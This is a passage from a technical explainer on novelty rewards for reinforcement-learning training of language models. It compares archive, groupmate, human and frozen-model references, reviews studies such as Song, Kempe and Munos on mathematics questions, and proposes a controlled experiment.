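Game theory supports measuring novelty against all past outputs rather than only the latest policy's. *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching* (2019) treats exploration as a game between a policy and a model that estimates how often the policy visits each situation. The policy seeks situations that the model rates as unlikely, and the model then updates its estimates. In fictitious play, each side responds to the average of all the other side's past versions, not just the latest one. This converges to an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. Unlike a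 memory of the six latest responses, an archive of every output fits this procedure because it is in effect a sample from the average of all past policies.

However, the convergence result applies to the averages, so the paper explores with the average of the past policies instead of the final one. In the fruit example, if the developer saved the policy at each of the six steps in the table and picked one at random for every request, users would hear quince half the time, mango a third of the time and banana a sixth of the time. Two answers would differ 61 percent of the time, although each saved policy gives only one fruit. Serving several copies of a large model is expensive, and a developer who plans to release only the final policy also needs a groupmate term in the reward.

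### When the reward moves

An archive reward is nonstationary by design, and some training methods handle that badly. GRPO is fairly safe, because it scores all the responses in a group against the same version of the archive. Other methods train a critic, a network that predicts the expected reward, and use its prediction as the baseline. *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) points out that exploration bonuses start high and shrink, so the critic needs more data to track them and old bonuses persist in its estimates. Suppose a critic has learned to predict a reward of 0.71 from step 1 of the fruit table. In step 2, the best available answer, mango, gets a reward of 0.35 and an advantage of −0.36, so training makes it less likely.

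Replay, in which a program reuses past outputs to save computation, causes a related error when the novelty scores are out of date. Some of the molecule-generating systems in *Utilizing Reinforcement Learning for de novo Drug Design* add 64 past molecules to each batch of 128 new ones. If a program replayed a quince with its original novelty bonus of 0.71 instead of its current 0.32, it would push the policy back toward an answer that is already common in the archive. To avoid this, the program should store each output's quality score and recompute its novelty score at each reuse.

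As the bonuses shrink, the balance between novelty and quality also changes. When the counts in an archive quadruple, the bonuses halve, so a novelty weight that suited the start of training is too small later. The shrinking bonuses also make training curves hard to read. Over the six steps in the table, the average bonus falls from 0.71 to 0.22, even though the policy makes the best possible choice each time.

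**A fixed probe set.** The simplest fix for the curves is to set aside some outputs at the start and rescore them regularly. With one of each fruit as the probe set, the average bonus falls from 0.35 before step 1 to 0.18 after step 6. The probe answers stay the same, so the fall comes entirely from changes in the archive. To compare two policies from different points in training, the developer can score both policies' outputs against the same saved copy of the archive.

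Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, applied the same kind of check to a different reward that changed during training. They trained a model to propose changes to how other language models are built and trained. A second, frozen model used records of real experiments to predict how much each proposal would help, and the researchers added new records three times during the main run. Rescoring the same proposals with only the original records lowered the share of pairs that the second model ranked correctly from 0.61 to 0.46.

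**Freezing for a segment.** A program can also keep the reward fixed for a segment of training and update it between segments. Lin and colleagues updated their records after steps 16, 40 and 64, so the reward was fixed within each of four segments. For a novelty reward, the program could compute the average bonus at the start of a segment and divide every bonus in that segment by it. This keeps novelty's weight relative to quality steady from one segment to the next without changing the scale at every step. The program could also freeze the archive, but the archive would then be a fixed reference until the next update, and a long segment would give the policy time to converge on one answer.

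Zhang and colleagues keep only the 30 percent of tokens with the highest bonuses in each response to a mathematics problem, so the cutoff falls along with the bonuses and needs no retuning. They then standardise the bonuses within the group, which keeps them at a similar size however large the counts become. Because the standardised bonuses never fade by themselves, Zhang and colleagues lower their weight on a schedule, from a peak at step 10 toward a tenth of that peak at step 200.

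**The archive in the input.** *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* notes that the counts are the only part of a count bonus that changes during training. If the policy receives the counts as input, the same input and response always earn the same bonus, so the reward is stationary. For a language model, the prompt could list earlier answers, as in "Name a fruit. Earlier answers: apple, apple, banana."

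Lin and colleagues use a similar method. Their model sees up to eight earlier proposals with their outcomes at the start of training, and a proposal that repeats one of them ranks below every valid proposal in its group. The method suits repeated requests within a conversation, where the earlier answers are already in the prompt. A model trained this way may still give the same answer to everyone who starts a new conversation, since their prompts contain no earlier answers to avoid.

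## Testing one reference against another

Most experiments on novelty rewards compare one reference with ordinary training, so they don't show which reference works better. The most direct comparison of two references is in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, where Yuda Song, Julia Kempe and Remi Munos trained the same models on the same mathematics questions with two novelty scores. One score compared an answer with every answer the run had already given to that question, and the other compared it with the other answers in its group.

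### How lost variety spreads between questions

The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base. Each trained on an easy set of 7,500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and separately on a medium set of 3,840 questions from DAPO's training data. A checker treated two answers as the same if they were mathematically equivalent.

Song and colleagues first compared ordinary GRPO with repeated sampling from the untrained model. A run that samples 16 answers to each question on every pass through the training set has sampled 800 answers per question after 50 passes, so the fair comparison is with 800 from the untrained model. GRPO solved questions faster than the untrained model at first, but it then slowed down and had solved fewer by the end.

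The trained policy gave fewer distinct answers to unsolved questions than the untrained model did. Unsolved questions contribute nothing to GRPO's update, because all their answers earn 0, so the drop must come from training on other questions. Song and colleagues conclude that as the policy settles on one answer to each solved question, it also becomes less varied on the unsolved ones, which it can solve only by finding a new answer.

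The two methods leave different questions unsolved, which weakens this evidence. If GRPO solves fewer, its unsolved set includes some easier questions, and the model may give fewer distinct wrong answers to those. The spread is still plausible because training on any question updates the same parameters.

### A history bonus and a group penalty

The untrained models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even in a large sample, so a program can easily keep a count for each answer. The first score is a count bonus of the kind described in the previous section, with a separate count for each question:

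history bonus = the smaller of 1 and 1/√N

Here N is the number of times the run has given this answer to this question. The second score uses the group of eight:

group penalty = −(number of groupmates with the same answer) / 8

An answer that no groupmate shares scores 0, and eight identical answers score −7/8 each. The program multiplies the score by a weight of 0.1 for Llama or 0.2 for Qwen and, like *ExTra*, adds the result to the advantage after GRPO has subtracted the group mean. The update also skips the tokens of the final answer, because otherwise the policy could get the bonus by writing a different number after the same reasoning.

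The plain history bonus increased the number of training questions solved, but it clearly improved test scores only for Llama on the easy set. Song and colleagues suggest that it encourages too many repeat visits to wrong answers. Count bonuses come from problems with noisy rewards, where trying an option again improves the estimate of its value. A wrong answer to a mathematics question stays wrong, yet its bonus is still 0.5 when its count N reaches 4.

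They therefore subtracted a baseline so that the score could also be negative. One version subtracts the average bonus of the other seven answers in the group, which can reward a common answer if the others are even more common. For example, an answer that has occurred 100 times has a bonus of 0.10. If the others have each occurred 400 times, their bonuses are 0.05, so the first scores +0.05. The other version subtracts a constant. With a constant of 0.5, an answer scores above zero until its count reaches 4 and below zero after that. On the easy set the constant was 1, so the score could never be positive and only penalized repetition.

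When all eight answers in a group are correct, the ordinary advantages are zero, so a negative history score would be the only signal and would make a correct answer less likely. Song and colleagues therefore set the score to zero in these groups for both baseline versions. This exception also adds a push toward correct answers, because when the other seven answers are correct, the program subtracts the constant from the eighth only if it is wrong. Some of the benefit of the constant baseline may come from this push rather than from novelty.

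### What each score changed

The test questions came from MATH and the AIME and AMC competitions. The table shows GRPO alone, the history bonus with a constant baseline, and the group penalty. The accuracies are averages over the two models and two training sets, with three random seeds for each combination. The count of distinct answers comes from two seeds.

| Training | pass@1, last step | pass@32, last step | pass@32, best step | Distinct answers in 8, unsolved questions |
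|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.8% | 48.3% | 55.0% | 4.81 |
| History bonus | 32.0% | 49.4% | 55.0% | 4.86 |
| Group penalty | 31.5% | 51.0% | 54.9% | 5.39 |

During training, the history bonus solved more questions than the group penalty and found more distinct answers over time, but within a single group it produced hardly more variety than GRPO. The group penalty added about half a distinct answer per group on unsolved questions and nothing on solved ones, where all three methods gave about 2.3 distinct answers.

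The test results fit this pattern. At the last step, the history bonus was half a point ahead of the group penalty on a single attempt, but the group penalty was 1.6 points ahead on the best of 32. The 1.6-point lead comes mostly from two of the four combinations. Qwen trained on the easy set scored 57.8 percent with the history bonus and 61.0 with the group penalty, a gap several times the variation between seeds. On the medium set the scores were 58.9 and 59.4, a difference within that variation, and the history bonus with the group-average baseline scored higher than both, at 60.3.

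At their best steps, all three methods had a pass@32 of about 55 percent. By the last step, GRPO had lost almost seven points and the group penalty four. The history bonus and the group penalty therefore mainly slowed a later decline in pass@32, and a developer who stops at the best step would gain almost nothing on that measure from using either. Both still improved the success rate on a single attempt, which at the best step was 30.9 percent for GRPO, 32.5 for the history bonus and 31.8 for the group penalty.

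Song and colleagues point out the two failures already shown with the four fruits. The history bonus can lead to eight copies of the least-tried answer, and the group penalty can lead to the same eight answers on every pass. Neither failure occurred in full, and Song and colleagues regard the two scores as complementary.

Two further results limit the conclusions. A positive version of the group score, which gave 1 to answers unique in the group, brought no meaningful improvement, so the formula matters as well as the reference. The researchers also trained Llama on 996 questions that it had failed in all 512 attempts. Both scores had a larger advantage over GRPO during training on these questions, but no method improved the test scores.

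### Extending the comparison to open-ended text

Both scores depend on counting final answers, and a request for a story has no short list of answers to count. Song and colleagues limit their claims to questions that have few possible answers and a way to check them. Their theory explains why, using a simplified model in which many reasoning paths lead to a few answers. If trying one path taught the policy nothing about the others, and one path in 10,000 led to the correct answer, the policy would need thousands of attempts to find it. If trying one path identified every other path to the same answer, a question with 50 possible answers would take at most 50 attempts. Counting answers therefore helps only to the extent that training on one solution changes the probability of other solutions with the same answer.

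*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the counts with a measure of coverage. The language model represents each pair of responses as a vector v, and a matrix V summarises all past vectors. With λ as a small positive constant, I as the identity matrix and β as a weight,

V = λI + the sum of v vᵀ over past pairs

bonus = β × √(vᵀ V⁻¹ v)

Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and length 1, λ and β are both 1, and 99 past vectors all point along the first axis. A new vector along that axis earns 0.10, one along the second axis earns 1, and one halfway between them earns 0.71. If every answer had its own axis, the formula would reduce to a count bonus of β/√(N + λ). The method is meant to find comparisons that past preference data covers poorly, not to give users variety. But a developer could also build V from the other responses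 in the group instead of past ones, to compare the two references on open-ended text with a single formula.

No published study appears to have repeated the mathematics comparison or run it on open-ended text. The Team-GRPO experiments used groupmates on open-ended prompts but had no archive, and *ExTra* combined an archive with groupmates without testing them separately. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) applied a score like the group penalty to agents that look up documents, adding 0.1 to the reward when no other attempt in the training batch had retrieved the same set of paragraphs. The bonus did no better than the plain reward. This is weak evidence, because a memory conflict stopped the run at step 700 of 1,000, and the untrained model already tried 40 to 45 different search sequences per problem, which left little room for improvement.

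### Combining two references

If an archive and groupmates have opposite weaknesses, using both is an obvious idea. Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023) studied a similar combination with game-playing agents in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*. Their global bonus shrinks the more often the agent has visited a place during all of training. Their episodic bonus rewards the first visit within the current attempt at the game. The table shows the agent's average reward in one game, where it had to find its way through rooms with lava walls.

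| Different maps in training | Global bonus | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| A new map every time | 0.00 | 0.87 |

The global bonus failed with many maps because a spot that was worthless on one map could be the goal on the next, and the agent had already used up the bonus there. When the program counted on-screen messages such as "The door opens!" instead of positions, the global bonus scored 0.99 even with a new map every time, while the episodic bonus scored 0.59. Likewise, an archive shared across prompts should suit heroes' names but not final answers in mathematics, since the answer 12 to one question is no evidence of whether 12 is worth trying on another.

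Henaff and colleagues combined the two kinds of bonus on 16 games. Adding a global bonus to the episodic one brought no meaningful improvement over the episodic bonus alone, but multiplying them did for two of the three global bonuses they tried. They suggest that adding doesn't help because the global bonus shrinks throughout training while the episodic one resets with each attempt, so the episodic bonus comes to dominate the sum.

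The four-fruit example shows how this would happen with language models. With counts of 70, 20, 8 and 2, the archive bonus of 1/√N is 0.59 higher for quince than for apple, and the groupmate score is 0.68 higher. If the policy keeps the same proportions until the counts are 100 times as large, the archive gap shrinks to 0.06 while the groupmate gap stays at 0.68, so the sum behaves almost like a groupmate reward. A score measured against human writing or a frozen model doesn't shrink either, so with one of those as the second reference, the reward gradually turns into distance from a fixed reference, and the policy can converge on one answer.

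A sum rewards an answer that is novel by either measure, while a product rewards only an answer that is novel by both. Eight quinces in one group average 0.71 under the sum and 0 under the product, because none has a groupmate that differs from it. A group with two of each fruit averages 1.21 under the sum and 0.30 under the product. As the counts grow, quince's score under the product stays about 19 times apple's, but both scores shrink, so the program has to rescale the product now and then to keep it from becoming negligible next to quality. The program should also measure novelty within a group by the share of groupmates that differ. Responses in a group have no order, so a yes-or-no check for uniqueness would give zero to both of two responses that found the same new answer.

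Novelty can also outweigh quality in the reward, which is why Maniparambil and colleagues cap their bonus. The revised version of *Evolving Language Models without Labels* uses separate reward ranges instead. A response that gives the majority answer earns between 0.5 and 1 depending on its novelty, and a valid response that gives another answer earns between −1 and −0.5, so novelty can't raise the second above the first. Removing the novelty part lowered pass@16 on the 2024 AIME problems from 43.2 to 27.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 500 MATH problems. But the program stretches the novelty scores within each group to run from 0 to 1, so a trivial difference between two near-identical solutions can still move their rewards half a point apart.

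### A fair test in seven steps

The mathematics comparison changed more than the reference. The two scores had different formulas and ranges, Song and colleagues described the exception for all-correct groups only for the history bonus, and they compared the runs at equal numbers of steps. A cleaner test would go as follows:

1. **Use one distance and one formula.** A single classifier decides whether two answers differ, and the novelty score is always the share of reference answers that differ from the response. For the frozen copy, the program should sample answers and not read probabilities, because a likelihood score would change the distance as well as the reference.
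2. **Put the scores on one scale, then use one weight.** Across the four fruits, the starting scores span 0.68 against groupmates but only 0.35 against the human answers, so equal weights would give the human reference about half the push. Dividing each score by its standard deviation over the untrained model's answers fixes this. The test should also run at half and double the weight, in case the ranking depends on it.
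3. **Use one quality gate.** Only answers that pass the same check earn novelty.
4. **Use one way of computing advantages.** Team-GRPO suits every reference. With a fixed reference or an archive, its credit reduces to the response's reward minus the average reward of its groupmates, so the developer can use the same code throughout.
5. **Compare at equal KL divergence from the starting model.** Gao and colleagues did this for Team-GRPO, since moving further from the starting model can reduce variety by itself. The program should save the policy every ten steps and compare versions at distances that every run reached.
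6. **Use at least five seeds, with the same prompts in the same order for each reference.** Gao and colleagues measured a gap of 1.91 distinct answers between two methods with three seeds, give or take 0.90. Five seeds with the same variation would narrow the margin to about 0.45. Differences between references are likely to be smaller than the gap they measured.
7. **Measure with something the reward didn't use.** Gao and colleagues noticed that their training reward and their benchmark's scorer came from the same family of models, so they added a judge from another developer. Each reference would also look best on its own score.

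### A small design

The test could use one small open model and 200 prompts that have short open-ended answers, such as "Name a fruit" or "Give a metaphor for time". Each prompt needs 50 answers from people and 50 from the frozen copy. With 16 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and 500 steps, each prompt comes up 40 times and its archive grows to 320 answers. Testing six versions of the reward with five seeds each would take 30 runs of 64,000 responses each.

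The measurements should use 100 new prompts, because variety on the training prompts may not carry over to others. They should also include 100 factual questions. If lost variety spreads from one question to another, added variety may spread too, which would lower accuracy on these questions. In the table, "good" means that the outside judge accepts the answer.

| Reference | Result that would favour it |
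|---|---|
| None (quality only) | The other rewards have no lead at equal KL divergence |
| Groupmates | Most distinct good answers in ten samples for a new prompt |
| Archive | Most distinct good answers over the whole run |
| Human answers | Largest share of good answers that a second group of people didn't give |
| Frozen copy | Largest share of good answers missing from a new sample of the untrained model |
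| Groupmates × archive | Ties with groupmates on ten samples and with the archive over the whole run |

The second group of people and the new sample matter because the policy could learn to avoid the particular 50 answers in its reference set without becoming more original. For either fixed reference, the developer should also check that the ten-sample count is no lower than in the quality-only run.

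For mathematics, the test would need one more run, trained directly for the best of K attempts. Takashiro and colleagues use this approach instead of exploration bonuses, which they argue need careful tuning against the task reward. If this run matches the one with the best novelty reward on pass@k, the developer can do without a reference set.

The schedule of prompts should match the developer's real training run, since an archive for each prompt helps only when prompts come back.
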